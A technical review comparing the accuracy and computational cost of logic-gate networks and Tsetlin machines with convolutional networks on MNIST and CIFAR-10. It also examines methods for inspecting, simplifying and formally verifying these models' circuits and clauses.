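The simple convolutional network in the table below comes from *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024). It has 1.97 million parameters, consists mainly of 3 by 3 convolutions and max-pooling, and averages 94% accuracy after about 18 seconds of training on one GPU. The strong convolutional network is the 20-layer residual network that Fojcik and colleagues used as the teacher for ResoLUT. The table also includes an older network from *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011) because it has results for both datasets.

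Both fully connected networks come from the 2022 tables of Petersen and colleagues. One received the same coarse bits as their small gate network, and the other received full colour. The single-gate network is by Wang and colleagues. Where a method uses separate models for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the row gives the largest model for each dataset.

| Model | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 error | Errors relative to the strong network |
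|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convolutional network (residual, 20 layers) | | 96.81% | 3.19% | 1.0 |
| ResoLUT-20 | | 95.59% | 4.41% | 1.4 |
| Simple convolutional network (2024) | | 94% | 6% | 1.9 |
| LogicTreeNet | 99.29% | 86.29% | 13.71% | 4.3 |
| Tsetlin composite, 22 machines | | 82.8% | 17.2% | 5.4 |
| Convolutional network from 2011 | 99.65% | 80.49% | 19.51% | 6.1 |
| Single convolutional Tsetlin machine | 99.11% | 75.4% | 24.6% | 7.7 |
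| Fully connected network, full colour | | 74.3% | 25.7% | 8.1 |
| Single-gate convolutional network | 99.38% | 72.56% | 27.44% | 8.6 |
| Flat gate network | 98.47% | 62.14% | 37.86% | 11.9 |
| Fully connected network, coarse bits | 98.40% | 50.79% | 49.21% | 15.4 |

The last column compares error rates because accuracies can make a large difference look small. LogicTreeNet's accuracy of 86.29% is 10.5 points below the residual network's 96.81%. On 10,000 test images, LogicTreeNet makes 1,371 errors and the residual network makes 319, a ratio of about 4.3. The Tsetlin composite makes 5.4 times as many errors as the residual network, and ResoLUT-20 makes 1.4 times as many.

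These ratios depend on which convolutional network is the reference. LogicTreeNet makes 2.3 times as many errors as the simple network and the composite makes 2.9 times as many, while ResoLUT-20 makes about a quarter fewer. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) reports an average accuracy of 85.84% for a baseline convolutional network over ten training runs. LogicTreeNet, the best gate network trained directly on images, therefore roughly matches a plain convolutional network from 2017 but not a small one from 2024. Even the strong network is less accurate than a vision transformer cited by Grønningsæter and colleagues, a much larger type of network with 632 million parameters, which classifies more than 99% of CIFAR-10 correctly.

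### Why MNIST says little

Every convolutional model with an MNIST figure in the table exceeds 99% accuracy, and the flat and fully connected networks exceed 98%, so there are few errors to compare. LogicTreeNet misclassifies about 71 of the 10,000 test digits, and the single Tsetlin machine misclassifies 89. If errors occur independently, the difference between two such counts would vary by chance by about √(71 + 89), or 13 digits. A difference of 18 is therefore weak evidence that LogicTreeNet is better. On CIFAR-10, LogicTreeNet makes 349 fewer errors than the composite, about seven times the variation expected by chance.

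Accuracy on MNIST also poorly predicts accuracy on photographs. The single-gate network makes slightly fewer errors than LogicTreeNet on MNIST (62 against 71) but twice as many on CIFAR-10. MNIST was nearly solved by 2011, when the convolutional network from that year made 35 errors on it, but the same network misclassified 1,951 CIFAR-10 images, almost a fifth of the test set.

A claim of parity based on several datasets can have the same weakness. Shende and colleagues write that the convolutional Tsetlin machine has shown comparable performance on MNIST, Kuzushiji-MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-2. The first three contain small grey images and the fourth has only two classes, so none of them tests whether a model can tell ten kinds of object apart in colour photographs.

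### Peaks, means and selected models

The table gives 99.11% for the convolutional Tsetlin machine on MNIST instead of the better-known 99.4%, which is the peak of a single run. The lower figure comes from Thambawita and colleagues, who registered their test plan in advance, used published settings without tuning them, and measured accuracy after the final pass through the data. It is the mean of five runs with different random seeds. On Fashion-MNIST the same procedure gave 90.06%, compared with the 91.5% peak from 2019. Reporting the best pass instead of the final one explains only part of the difference, because their machines were also trained for less time.

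Selecting a model is legitimate if the selection doesn't use the test images. Petersen and colleagues reported 99.35% accuracy on MNIST for a model chosen using held-out training images, while models of that size averaged 99.29%. The higher figure suits someone who also plans to train several models and keep the best, but a comparison with another method's average score should use the lower one.

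A plus-or-minus figure can also be misleading. Grønningsæter and colleagues average accuracy over the last 25 passes of training and report the variance between those passes. The variance of 0.01 for their 82.8% composite shows that its accuracy had stopped changing, but not how much the accuracy would differ if the composite were trained again from scratch. By contrast, the 95.59% for ResoLUT-20 is a mean over three seeds with a standard deviation of 0.06 points, so its 1.22-point gap to the teacher is very unlikely to be due to chance.

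### Data augmentation

Training on shifted or mirrored copies of the images (augmentation) can change which method is most accurate. In *Interpolated-MLPs* (2024), a convolutional network trained on CIFAR images without augmentation overfitted and did worse than a fully connected one. Random crops and mirroring improved every model, and two designs that had been less accurate than the fully connected network overtook it. In *Scaling MLPs* (2023), a fully connected network pretrained on 12 million images without augmentation did worse on CIFAR-10 than one trained from scratch with augmentation.

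In the table, the fully connected network with full colour was trained with augmentation and the flat gate network was not, so the 12-point gap between them overstates the disadvantage of gates. The strong convolutional network had even more help, training for 600 passes with mirrored and shifted images and with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. The simple network also averages its outputs for each test image and its mirror image, which none of the logic models in the table is known to do.

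Data augmentation raised the accuracy of a rebuilt LogicTreeNet-M by 2.2 points, but adding mirrored images lowered the best single Tsetlin machine's accuracy from 75.4% to 74.1%. The variance in its accuracy over the last training passes also rose from 0.09 to 1.35. Grønningsæter and colleagues used the same settings with and without mirrored images, so tuning the settings for the mirrored images might have avoided the loss.

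### Input precision

The fairest comparison between gates and weighted sums gives both the same input bits. In Petersen and colleagues' 2022 comparison on CIFAR-10, the small gate network narrowly led, 51.27% to 50.79%. *From MNIST to ImageNet* repeated the comparison with different networks and got three-run averages of 50.88% for gates and 49.87% for the largest of three fully connected networks. A better group-sum temperature raised the gate network to 54.72%. The paper doesn't describe similar tuning for the fully connected networks, so the evidence supports parity more clearly than a lead for gates.

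The same paper shows how much the input can matter on clothing images.

| Fashion-MNIST | Gate network | Largest fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Grey test images | 88.90% | 89.01% |
| Thresholded test images | 78.35% | 77.66% |

Thresholding lowered each model's accuracy by more than ten points, while the two models differed by less than one point on either input. Someone who compared the gate network on bits with the fully connected network on grey values would wrongly attribute the whole gap to gates. However, the models had trained on grey images, so part of the loss comes from the change of input. A single bit per pixel can work much better. The convolutional Tsetlin machine that scored 90.06% on Fashion-MNIST also used one bit per pixel, with a threshold adapted to the surrounding brightness.

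These experiments show parity only with fully connected networks. A comparable test for LogicTreeNet-M would use a convolutional network given the same three-threshold input. Petersen and colleagues don't include one, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gap comes from the coarse input and how much from the gates.

### Help from a teacher

Petersen and colleagues trained LogicTreeNet to 86.29% accuracy using a neural-network teacher and fixed edge detectors. This is often described as the best result for a logic network trained from scratch, which is true in the sense that LogicTreeNet wasn't converted from an ordinary network.

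Of the gate networks in the table that use neither aid, the single-gate network is the most accurate, at 72.56%, but it makes 8.6 times as many errors as the strong convolutional network. Without a teacher, a single Tsetlin machine reaches 75.4% and the composite reaches 82.8%, although some of the composite's machines take fixed edge features as input. LogicTreeNet's lead over Tsetlin machines may therefore depend on its teacher. Testing this would require training the largest LogicTreeNet without one.

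The strong convolutional network was also trained with teacher networks, and it was then the teacher for ResoLUT-20. The ratio of 1.4 between the two therefore measures how much accuracy was lost in the conversion. ResoLUT-20 also beats the simple network's 94%, but that comparison favours ResoLUT-20 because the simple network was trained on the labels alone.

### Single models and ensembles

The Tsetlin composite combines 22 machines, so its natural counterpart is a group of convolutional networks. Combining the machines cut the error rate from 24.6% for the best single machine to 17.2%, a reduction of 30%. In *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, combining ten convolutional networks raised accuracy from 85.84% to 86.75%, which reduced errors by about 6%. The Tsetlin machines probably gained more partly because they received differently encoded images,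 so their errors varied more and could cancel out, while the ten networks shared one design.

For a builder who can run only one machine, the error ratio to the strong network is 7.7 instead of 5.4, and that assumes a machine with 64,000 clauses. The moderate-sized machine that Helin and colleagues trained reached 65% accuracy, so it made about eleven times as many errors as the strong network.

### Equal accuracy or equal cost

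Logic-gate networks compare much better when the amount of computation is fixed. They are usually compared with binary neural networks, which restrict weights to −1 and +1 so that simple gates can replace most multiplications. FINN, a binary network for FPGAs, reaches 80.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. LogicTreeNet-B reaches 80.17% with 16 million gate operations, compared with 901 million for FINN according to Petersen and colleagues. On FPGAs, LogicTreeNet-B classifies an image in 24 nanoseconds, while FINN takes 45.6 microseconds.

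The size of the advantage depends on the method of counting operations. Fojcik and colleagues estimate only about 0.4 billion operations for a version of FINN with the same accuracy, which reduces the factor from 56 to about 25. They also list FracBNN, another binary network, with 89.10% accuracy and an estimated 0.45 billion operations. These figures conflict with Petersen and colleagues' claim that every published network below 4 billion gates was less accurate than their largest LogicTreeNet. FracBNN still needs about seven times as many operations as that model, so the advantage at low operation counts remains.

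Pruning can also shrink conventional networks. Petersen and colleagues cite a residual network that reached 76.87% accuracy after 99.9% of its connections had been removed, using an estimated 140 million gate operations. LogicTreeNet-B is more accurate and uses about a ninth as many. There is therefore good evidence that logic-gate networks are more accurate than conventional networks when only a few million operations are available. Nobody has shown this for accuracies well above 86% with gates that learn directly from images.

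ResoLUT-20 reaches higher accuracies but needs 13.3 billion operations. Its teacher would need at least 800 billion, or 60 times as many, if a circuit had to carry out all the floating-point arithmetic. Each output in the teacher's blocks reads 32 channels through a 3 by 3 window, which adds up to about 0.4 billion multiplications per image and as many additions, and Petersen and colleagues put a floating-point operation at more than 1,000 gate operations. This is a rough upper estimate of the reduction, because a designer would normally convert the teacher to 8-bit integers first, and multiplying those takes far fewer gate operations.

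The amount of computation is harder to compare for Tsetlin machines because the papers seldom report the number of gate operations. The 82.8% composite has about 1.4 million clauses, and 20 of its 22 machines test every clause at 529 to 900 positions in the image. A program can stop testing a clause at a position as soon as one literal is false, but the composite may still need a lot of computation even though each operation is simple.

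### Harder photographs and more classes

Gate networks no longer match fully connected networks when photographs fall into many classes. *From MNIST to ImageNet* tested this with up to 1,000 classes on ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet with the photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The flat gate networks had six layers of 256,000 gates, the fully connected network had three layers of 512 neurons, and both received binary inputs. With the best temperature, the gate network came close to the fully connected network's accuracy for up to 100 classes. Beyond that, none of the tested gate networks matched it, and doubling each layer to 512,000 gates made no significant difference. The claim in an early figure caption that gate networks "consistently outperform" fully connected ones with up to 2,000 classes applies to artificial patterns of bits.

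Fully connected networks are a low standard on CIFAR-100. In the same paper, the largest one reached 22.77% accuracy and a flat gate network reached 22.54%. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) raised the accuracy of flat gate networks to 30.60% with a different wiring pattern and more layers. The convolutional baseline from 2017 averaged 63.38%.

In October 2026, Park and colleagues conceded in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* that gate networks still trail convolutional networks and transformers in accuracy. ResoLUT's accuracies of 78.87% on CIFAR-100 and 53.69% on ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels seem to contradict this. It trails its teacher by 4.6 points on both datasets, but makes 1.3 times as many errors as the teacher on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 times as many on ImageNet. The ratio is lower on ImageNet mainly because the teacher misclassifies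 41.7% of the images, so a ratio near 1 on a hard dataset doesn't mean the loss of accuracy is small.

The two findings are compatible because ResoLUT takes its features from an already trained convolutional network. Fojcik and colleagues write that networks made only of gates and lookup tables and trained from scratch are "clearly less accurate at every size". In their CIFAR-10 comparison, no such network exceeds LogicTreeNet's accuracy of 86.29%.

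## Inspecting a trained logic-gate network

A trained gate network comes with a complete list of its gates and connections. Researchers can shorten that list, trace parts of it or analyze it with a solver, depending on which property they want to examine. The last column of the table gives the largest network in the main published tests.

| Procedure | Property it serves | Largest network tested |
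|---|---|---|
| Simplifying the circuit | traceable, and cheaper to check | 11.8 million gates, counting every kernel position |
| Following one vote back to the pixels | traceable | |
| Counting gate types in each layer | none directly, but useful for diagnosing training | 48,000 gates |
| Mapping the pixels behind an output | traceable for one image, and meant to be understandable | 5,000 gates |
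| Proving a property of the whole network | checkable | 900 gates |

### Simplifying the circuit

Many gates in a trained network are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues remove them with a program that starts at the output gates, works back towards the image, and drops every gate it doesn't reach. The program replaces each pass-through gate with a direct connection and builds each NOT into the next gate. For example, if NOT p feeds input A of an AND gate, the two become the single gate B AND NOT A, with p as the new A. The program also uses a single source for all constants.

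Removing one gate often makes others unnecessary. A pass-through gate ignores one of its inputs, so the gate that supplied that input may no longer be needed, and then the same may be true of the gates before it.

| Dataset | Gates before | Left, fixed wiring | Left, learned wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 48,000 | 26,900 (56%) | 25,000 (52%) |
| MNIST | 384,000 | 214,000 (56%) | 190,000 (49%) |
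| CIFAR-10 | 48,000 | 27,000 (56%) | 27,000 (56%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 512,000 | 312,000 (61%) | 297,000 (58%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,280,000 | 780,000 (61%) | 705,000 (55%) |

The smaller circuit gives the same label as the original for every possible input, so accuracy does not change. This step should come first in any inspection, but it only halves the amount of circuit to inspect.

The program can't detect when two gates compute the same function in different ways. Kresse and colleagues looked for such duplicates in the CIFAR-10 networks from their study of learned wiring. They wrote each gate as a formula over the image bits, simplified the formulas and grouped gates that might be equivalent. They then used a SAT solver to determine whether two gates in a group could ever give different outputs. If not, they replaced one gate with the other.

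In a network of 36,000 gates that had learned only the wiring of its first layer, removing the unused gates left 32,058, and merging duplicates removed only 161 more. When all three layers had learned their wiring, merging removed 4,078 of 35,514 gates. Both networks ended up at about the same size, so learning more of the wiring had mainly created duplicates. These counts come from one training run per network.

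Shrinking the circuit further changes what it computes. Kresse and colleagues also merged gates whose outputs were merely similar across the training images. This cut a 9,000-gate network to about 4,500 gates, and the result was as accurate as a network trained at that size from the start. An account of the smaller circuit is exact only for that circuit, so anyone who wants to rely on the account should also deploy the smaller circuit.

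### Following one vote

In a six-layer network, each output gate's vote depends on at most 63 gates and 64 image bits, because each gate has two inputs and the number of gates involved at most doubles with each layer back from the output. At one gate per second, a person could work through them in about a minute.

The 48,000-gate MNIST network of Petersen and colleagues has 800 votes per class, though. Tracing each vote separately would take 800 × 63 = 50,400 steps, more than the network has gates, because the votes share many gates. The table counts each gate only once. All figures are upper limits before simplification.

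| Layer | Gates behind one vote | Gates behind one class score | Gates in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 3,200 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,400 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 32 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 63 | 28,000 | 48,000 |

A single class score can therefore involve more than half of the network. Explaining why the network chose 3 over 5 requires two class scores, which together can involve 35,200 gates. The votes share pixels even more than they share gates. The 800 votes have 51,200 paths back to the image's 784 pixels, or about 65 paths per pixel.

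For a particular image, a trace can be much shorter. If one input to an AND gate is 0, the output is 0, so the trace can ignore the other input. With an XOR gate, the trace always has to follow both inputs. If a layer is an even mix of AND-like and OR-like gates, and all four input combinations are equally common, the trace has to follow 1.25 inputs per gate on average. A vote with an XOR at the top and five such layers below it would depend on about 2 × 1.25⁵ ≈ 6 bits of the image instead of 64. If all the gates were XORs, it would depend on all 64.

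Six bits are easy to list, but the list changes from image to image and isn't always unique. When both inputs of an AND gate are 0, either one alone explains the output, so the person or program doing the trace has to pick one.

### Counting gate types

A histogram of the gate types in each layer gives the quickest overview of a trained network. Petersen and colleagues made one for their CIFAR-10 network, which has four layers of 12,000 gates. AND, NAND, OR and NOR were common in the first layer. The second and third layers had more gates that pass on or negate a single input. XOR and XNOR were the most common gates in the last layer. Constant gates were rare in the first three layers and absent from the last.

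Petersen and colleagues interpret the single-input gates in the middle as shortcuts that let the network use fewer layers where a simple combination is enough. These gates also help explain why simplification removes so many gates. Tracing has to include both branches below each XOR gate at the end, because the effect of one branch depends on the value of the other. For the same reason, there are many votes for which neither a dark nor a blank pixel always counts in favor.

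Petersen and colleagues found it interesting that implications such as "A implies B" were infrequent. That finding is hard to interpret because the type of an inner gate is partly arbitrary. Replacing a gate with its negation and adjusting the gates that use it leaves the network's output unchanged. Such replacements can turn an AND into an implication, but they never move a gate out of its family. The four families are the two constants, the four gates that depend on one input, XOR and XNOR, and the eight AND-like and OR-like gates. Counts of these families are therefore safer to compare between networks than counts of the sixteen individual gates.

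A builder can use the counts to spot a training problem, such as a layer full of constants that stops earlier layers from affecting the output. The counts don't help predict a label, and two networks with identical counts can compute entirely different functions.

### Mapping the pixels behind an output

*eXpLogic* (Wormald, Koblah and colleagues, 2025) traces all the paths leading to an output and draws the result as a picture. The program starts at an output gate with a plus sign and works back towards the image, flipping the sign whenever a connection inverts the signal. When a path reaches a pixel, the program records the current sign. At the end, it adds up the signs for each pixel.

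For the vote (p AND q) AND NOT r, the map shows a plus at p and q, where a dark pixel supports the vote, and a minus at r, where a blank pixel supports it. To explain a single decision, the program follows paths according to the gates' values for that image. To explain a class, it uses how often each gate outputs 1 across many images. It then repeats the search with different thresholds and averages the maps.

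The maps can make a pixel look irrelevant although many votes depend on it, because its signs cancel if it supports some votes when dark and others when blank. The maps also don't show which pixels have to occur together. XOR gates cause a further problem for the class maps because their inputs have no fixed sign, and the paper doesn't explain how the program treats them.

As printed, the pseudocode would never follow an inverted path when explaining a single image, because it requires a bit to be greater than 1. Any implementation of the method is therefore worth testing on small circuits first.

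Wormald and colleagues tested the method on five networks, each with two layers of 2,500 gates, trained on thresholded MNIST digits cropped to 20 by 20 pixels. The networks averaged 91.2% accuracy. Petersen and colleagues list 91.6% for a linear model, whose weights form a signed pixel map without any search. The experiment shows that the maps can be computed for gate networks, but a builder who needed only this level of accuracy could use a linear model instead.

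Some of the pictures are informative. The class maps for 0 and 1 resemble the average digit. In one example, the network misclassified an 8 as a 2, and the map links the error to a blank area in the centre. A correctly labelled 2 had 95 supporting pixels. The class with the most supporting pixels isn't always the one the network predicts, so a person can't determine the label by counting them.

Wormald and colleagues scored the maps by changing each correctly classified image step by step in the direction given by its map and measuring how much change it took to alter the predicted label. A shorter distance means that the map highlights pixels that matter more. They compared these distances with those for random directions and two standard gradient-based methods.

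| Direction of change | Average distance | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.9 | 92.1% |
| Gradient | 12.8 | 69.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| eXpLogic map for the image | 5.9 | 91.2% |
| eXpLogic map for the class | 5.6 | 92.0% |

The two gradient methods did worse than random directions, so beating them is weak evidence. Compared with random directions, the map for an individual image shortened the distance by a quarter, a real but modest gain. The class map for that digit did at least as well, so on this measure, tracing the individual decision added nothing.

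Wormald and colleagues also used the traces to extract a small network for each digit, keeping only the gates that affect that digit's score. Each one was about 86% smaller than the full network (the abstract gives 87%). Most of this reduction follows from the network's shape. With two layers, the 250 votes for a digit depend on at most 500 gates in the first layer, so at most 750 of the 5,000 gates can affect its score. In the six-layer network above, the same procedure could leave up to 28,000 of 48,000 gates.

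The small networks were also less useful than their average accuracy of 94.8% suggests. Each only had to decide whether an image showed its digit, and always answering "no" would have been right about 90% of the time. The network for the digit 8 reached 90.4%, and nearly half of the images it classified as 8s were other digits.

### Proving properties with a solver

Maps and traces describe how the network behaves on images that somebody has tried. A solver can cover every possible input. Besides fairness, Kresse and colleagues used their SAT method to check global robustness, which means that similar inputs always get the same label if the network is confident enough. They define confidence as

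confidence = votes for the winning class / votes for all classes

Confidence is the winning class's share of the votes, so 90 votes out of 120 give a confidence of 0.75. The property holds for a confidence threshold κ and a tolerance ε if no input with confidence above κ has a neighbour with a different label. A neighbour may differ by up to ε thermometer bits in each numerical feature. The solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates the property. Kresse and colleagues repeated the search with different values of κ to find, to within 0.05, the lowest value at which no such pair exists.

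Every fairness query at a fixed threshold took less than ten seconds on one of the largest networks (three layers of 300 gates) and one of the smallest. Queries took longer near the value of κ where the answer changes.

The width of the output layer affected verification time most. On a dataset of census records, widening the last layer made verification much slower, while widening the earlier layers had little effect. This is probably because the formula has to sort and count the votes, and more votes allow finer differences in confidence. The slowdown is a problem for image classifiers, because their accuracy usually depends on having many votes. The widest output layer in the study has 300 gates, compared with 8,000 in the small MNIST network.

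A proof can also be correct but apply to no valid input. For some settings on the census data, the solver confirmed robustness only above a confidence level that no valid input reaches. Kresse and colleagues therefore also checked whether any valid input reaches the required level, and anyone who reports such a proof should do the same.

It is harder to tell how much of the success is due to the gates. According to Kresse and colleagues, an earlier study of ordinary networks on similar data never proved one fair, because every run either found a counterexample or timed out. But that study tested a stricter property, since it had no adjustable confidence threshold. Solvers can also prove properties of image networks that aren't made of gates. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a verifier for ordinary networks to find circuits, meaning parts of a network that account for some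 behaviour, with provable guarantees. Its experiments include MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Questions about a few gates are much easier to answer than questions about a whole network. This is why the search for duplicates worked on a CIFAR-10 network with 36,000 gates. A gate in its third layer depends on at most eight image bits, so there are only 256 cases to check. By the same reasoning, a solver should easily handle a single vote in a six-layer network, and could prove, for instance, that the vote is never 1 when the centre pixel is blank. Builders can expect to prove properties of parts of an image classifier well before they can prove properties of its labels.

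### The argument about size

The argument that gate networks are easier to understand is that their connections are exact and sparse, so a person with enough time could in principle understand everything the network does. Explanations of ordinary networks usually cover only part of the computation, and something important could be hidden in the rest.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, provide evidence of how uncertain logic-gate explanations of a trained network can be. They trained a tiny ordinary network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, then tried every way of explaining it as a Boolean circuit. Many different parts of the network reproduced XOR perfectly on their own, and each part could be interpreted as logic gates in several ways. The usual criteria weren't enough to determine which explanation was right.

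A gate network removes much of this uncertainty because we know which gate is at each node and which activations count as a 1. We can still choose between higher-level descriptions, just as there can be two equally good explanations for the output of an AND gate, but we can compare any proposed description with the circuit.

Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update their bits by the same rule based on their neighbours, provide a good small example. Miotti and colleagues (2025) trained gate networks to learn such rules, and *From MNIST to ImageNet* lists their work as an extension of the method. One network learned to produce a checkerboard with a rule of only six gates, including a redundant AND gate. The rule is small enough for a person to study in full and see how it works.

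One objection to inspecting a network gate by gate is that image classifiers are far too large. At that size, gate networks and ordinary networks both have thousands or millions of nodes, so a person needs a higher-level description of either. The checkerboard rule is short because a checkerboard is a simple pattern, and there is no reason to expect a similarly short rule for telling cats from dogs.

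A related objection is that logical models aren't inherently easier to interpret than neural networks, and look that way because people usually write the examples by hand and label every part. A diagram that connects "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet pavement" looks easy to understand largely because of the names. If they were replaced with X, Y and Z, the mathematics would be the same, but a reader would learn little about pavements. The readable income rule from the truth-table network fits this view, because its inputs had names.

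The exact connections in a gate network help show how its parts affect one another, even if they don't help show what those parts stand for. Defenders of gate networks can therefore still claim an advantage, since understanding a network requires knowing both.

The evidence on image classifiers mostly supports the reply about size. Random wiring makes the gates hard to name, and training doesn't reward them for forming a recognisable part. Learned wiring picks pixels that are more useful for classification, but that doesn't necessarily make the gates easier to describe.

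Repetition can reduce the work of inspecting a network, since a person has to understand a repeated part only once. Convolution provides this saving because it uses the same kernel at every position in the image. Further savings are unlikely. Kresse and colleagues found few exact duplicates in the flat networks they examined, and the reported similarity between kernels in convolutional gate networks does not account for which pixels the kernels compare.

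How the votes are distributed across the output gates is a more basic problem. *From MNIST to ImageNet* deleted output gates at random from MNIST networks trained with different group-sum temperatures. With a low temperature, accuracy fell unevenly, which suggests that it depended on particular gates. With a high temperature, the information was spread more evenly across the gates, and many could be deleted without a significant loss of accuracy.

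If most votes are dispensable, even a perfect explanation of one vote explains very little about the label. The decision comes from the whole population of votes, the kind of higher-level object called for in the reply. A lower temperature would give individual votes more weight, but training on MNIST failed to converge at a temperature of 1. The settings that make a network accurate can therefore make its individual votes less informative.

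Deleting votes doesn't make the circuit small either. If the 48,000-gate network kept only 100 of its 800 votes per class, it could still use up to 31,000 gates, because the 1,000 votes left across all classes can depend on every gate in the first three layers.

It is still unknown whether people can understand any of this. Wormald and colleagues scored their maps by changing pixels and didn't ask people to predict what the network would do. Petersen and colleagues counted the gates in an image classifier but didn't work out what any of them responds to.

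The most promising network for such a test is probably a very shallow one. With learned wiring, a single layer of 8,000 gates reached 98.45% on MNIST, and each gate's vote depends on only two pixels. A typical rule might be "this pixel is dark and that one is blank". Each class has 800 of these rules, but they can be summarized exactly. A gate with inputs A and B equals a constant plus multiples of A, B and AB, so a class score is a constant plus a weighted sum of individual pixels and the products of at most 800 pixel pairs. A person could view the pixel weights as an image and list the pairs with the strongest weights.

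## Inspecting the clauses of a Tsetlin machine

A gate deep in a circuit takes its inputs from other gates, so its meaning depends on theirs. In an ordinary Tsetlin machine, every literal in a clause refers directly to a bit of the image or a position in it, so a person can draw the whole clause as a small picture without looking at the rest of the model.

### Reading a clause as a patch

To draw a convolutional clause, a program marks each pixel of an empty patch as "must be dark", "must be blank" or "ignored", and adds the range of positions that the location literals allow. The library by Thambawita and colleagues draws these patches and prints each clause's weight beside its patch.

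Granmo and colleagues show ten patches from their largest MNIST machine. One of them votes for the digit 0, and the lower seven of its ten rows are shown below. A # means "must be dark", a dash means "must be blank" and a dot means "ignored".

```
- - - - - - - - . .
- - . - - - . . . .
- - - - - - . . . #
- - - . . - . # # #
- . - - . . # # # .
. . . . . # # # . -
- - . . # # . . - -
```

The three rows above these contain no dark pixels. The location literals allow the patch's top left corner to lie in columns 1 to 6 and rows 6 to 8 of the image, which is 18 of the 361 possible positions. The clause therefore matches the upper left part of a 0, a stroke that rises to the right in the left half of the image, with nothing above it and the start of a hole below it.

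The description is exact enough to test on a new image. The clause requires 12 dark pixels and just over 50 blank ones, so a stray dot on any of those blank pixels prevents a match at that position. The clause doesn't require the rest of the loop, so a 9 or a 6 with the same curve in the same place also gets this vote for 0.

*Learning Dynamics, Pattern Recognition Capability and Interpretability of the Tsetlin Machine* explains why clauses look like this. Each clause is a template that keeps only the literals shared by several similar training images. Similarly written zeros share many blank pixels around the stroke, so blanks dominate the patch. The more images a clause combines, the fewer literals it keeps and the more general it becomes.

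Granmo and colleagues selected their ten patches to show how several patterns form a complete digit, and the four patches for 0 cover its four quarters. The machine has 80,000 clauses, so the ten patches show that some clauses are easy to read, but not how many.

### Importance scores

Reading clauses one at a time doesn't necessarily scale to thousands of them, according to Blakely and Granmo (2020), in *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*. They propose two scores that a program can calculate directly from the clauses. The global score measures how often a class uses a literal:

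global score of a literal = positive clauses that contain it / all clauses of the class

The local score explains a single prediction by counting only the positive clauses that match the input:

local score of a literal = matching positive clauses that contain it

If a feature takes up several bits, as a thermometer-coded value does, its score is the sum over those bits.

Neither score shows which literals have to be true together. Suppose one machine has learned A XOR B, with the positive clauses (A AND NOT B) and (B AND NOT A). Another has learned the opposite function, XNOR, with the positive clauses (A AND B) and (NOT A AND NOT B). If each machine also has two negative clauses, each of the four literals has a global score of 1/4 in both machines, even though the machines give opposite outputs for every input.

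The formulas also leave out the negative clauses and the clause weights, even though Blakely and Granmo used weighted machines in their experiments. A clause with a weight of 1 therefore counts as much as one with a weight of 100.

Blakely and Granmo tested the scores on tabular data and left convolutional machines to later work. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, they compared their global scores with SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction among the input features. Nearly all of the ten highest-ranked features matched, but the SHAP values were computed for a different model, made of decision trees. The match suggests that both models rely on similar features, but it is only indirect evidence that the scores describe the Tsetlin machine correctly.

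In *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines*, Halenka, Granmo and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of ranking features. They removed or replaced the features that each method ranked highest, trained ten new machines on the altered data and measured the accuracy. Of the four methods most often among the best, three were simple statistics that don't use the machine. Halenka and colleagues attribute this to the thermometer code. The test may also favour such statistics, because retraining shows which features are useful in the data rather than which ones the original machine relied on.

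They also drew the scores as pictures for a set of small handwritten digits. Some scores based on clause weights produced recognisable digits. Permutation importance, which measures how much performance drops when a feature's values are shuffled, was among the best methods in the removal tests, but they call its picture unreadable. How good a score's picture looks is therefore not a reliable guide to how well the score ranks the pixels.

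### Pictures of a decision and of a class

Shende and colleagues extended the idea to convolutional machines. Their MNIST model has 2,500 clauses shared by all ten classes, uses patches of 10 by 10 pixels and reaches 98.5% accuracy. The picture that explains a single decision, which they call a local interpretation, is made as follows:

1. Take every clause that has a positive weight for the class.
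2. Test the clause at each position in the image. Wherever it matches, add its "must be dark" pixels to one sheet and its "must be blank" pixels to another, at that position.
3. Multiply the clause's contribution to both sheets by its weight.
4. After adding up all the clauses, subtract the "blank" sheet from the "dark" sheet and scale the result to between −1 and 1.

Positive values appear in red, negative ones in blue, and pixels that no matching clause mentions in black. (As printed, the pseudocode replaces the totals with each new clause instead of adding to them, so anyone who implements it should correct that step.)

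On MNIST, the picture necessarily resembles the digit, because a clause matches only where all its literals are true. Every red pixel is therefore dark in the image, and every blue pixel is blank. Even if the machine mistook a 4 for a 9, the picture explaining the "9" would consist of pieces of the 4. The useful information is in the strength of the colours and in the areas that stay black.

The colours don't exactly measure votes either. A clause that matches at twenty positions votes once, but the program draws it twenty times. The picture also leaves out the clauses that voted against the class.

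A picture of a whole class isn't based on a particular image that would show where each clause matches, and a clause may be allowed to match in many places. The program therefore counts how often each clause matches at each position during training. It then draws the clause at all its permitted positions, giving more weight to those where it matched more often. Shende and colleagues call the result an approximation. In their MNIST pictures, the red areas form the digit and the blue areas show where there should be no ink.

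Shende and colleagues' harder dataset was CelebA, a collection of face photographs. They used images of 64 by 64 pixels and a model with 25,000 clauses, patches of 3 by 3 pixels and eight thermometer levels per colour. The model achieved an F1 score of 86.56%, but on only seven of the 40 attributes, in a subset chosen so that each was about equally common. This may explain much of why the CelebA scores in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* are far lower. Shende and colleagues concede that uneven class sizes limit the use of their model on the full dataset.

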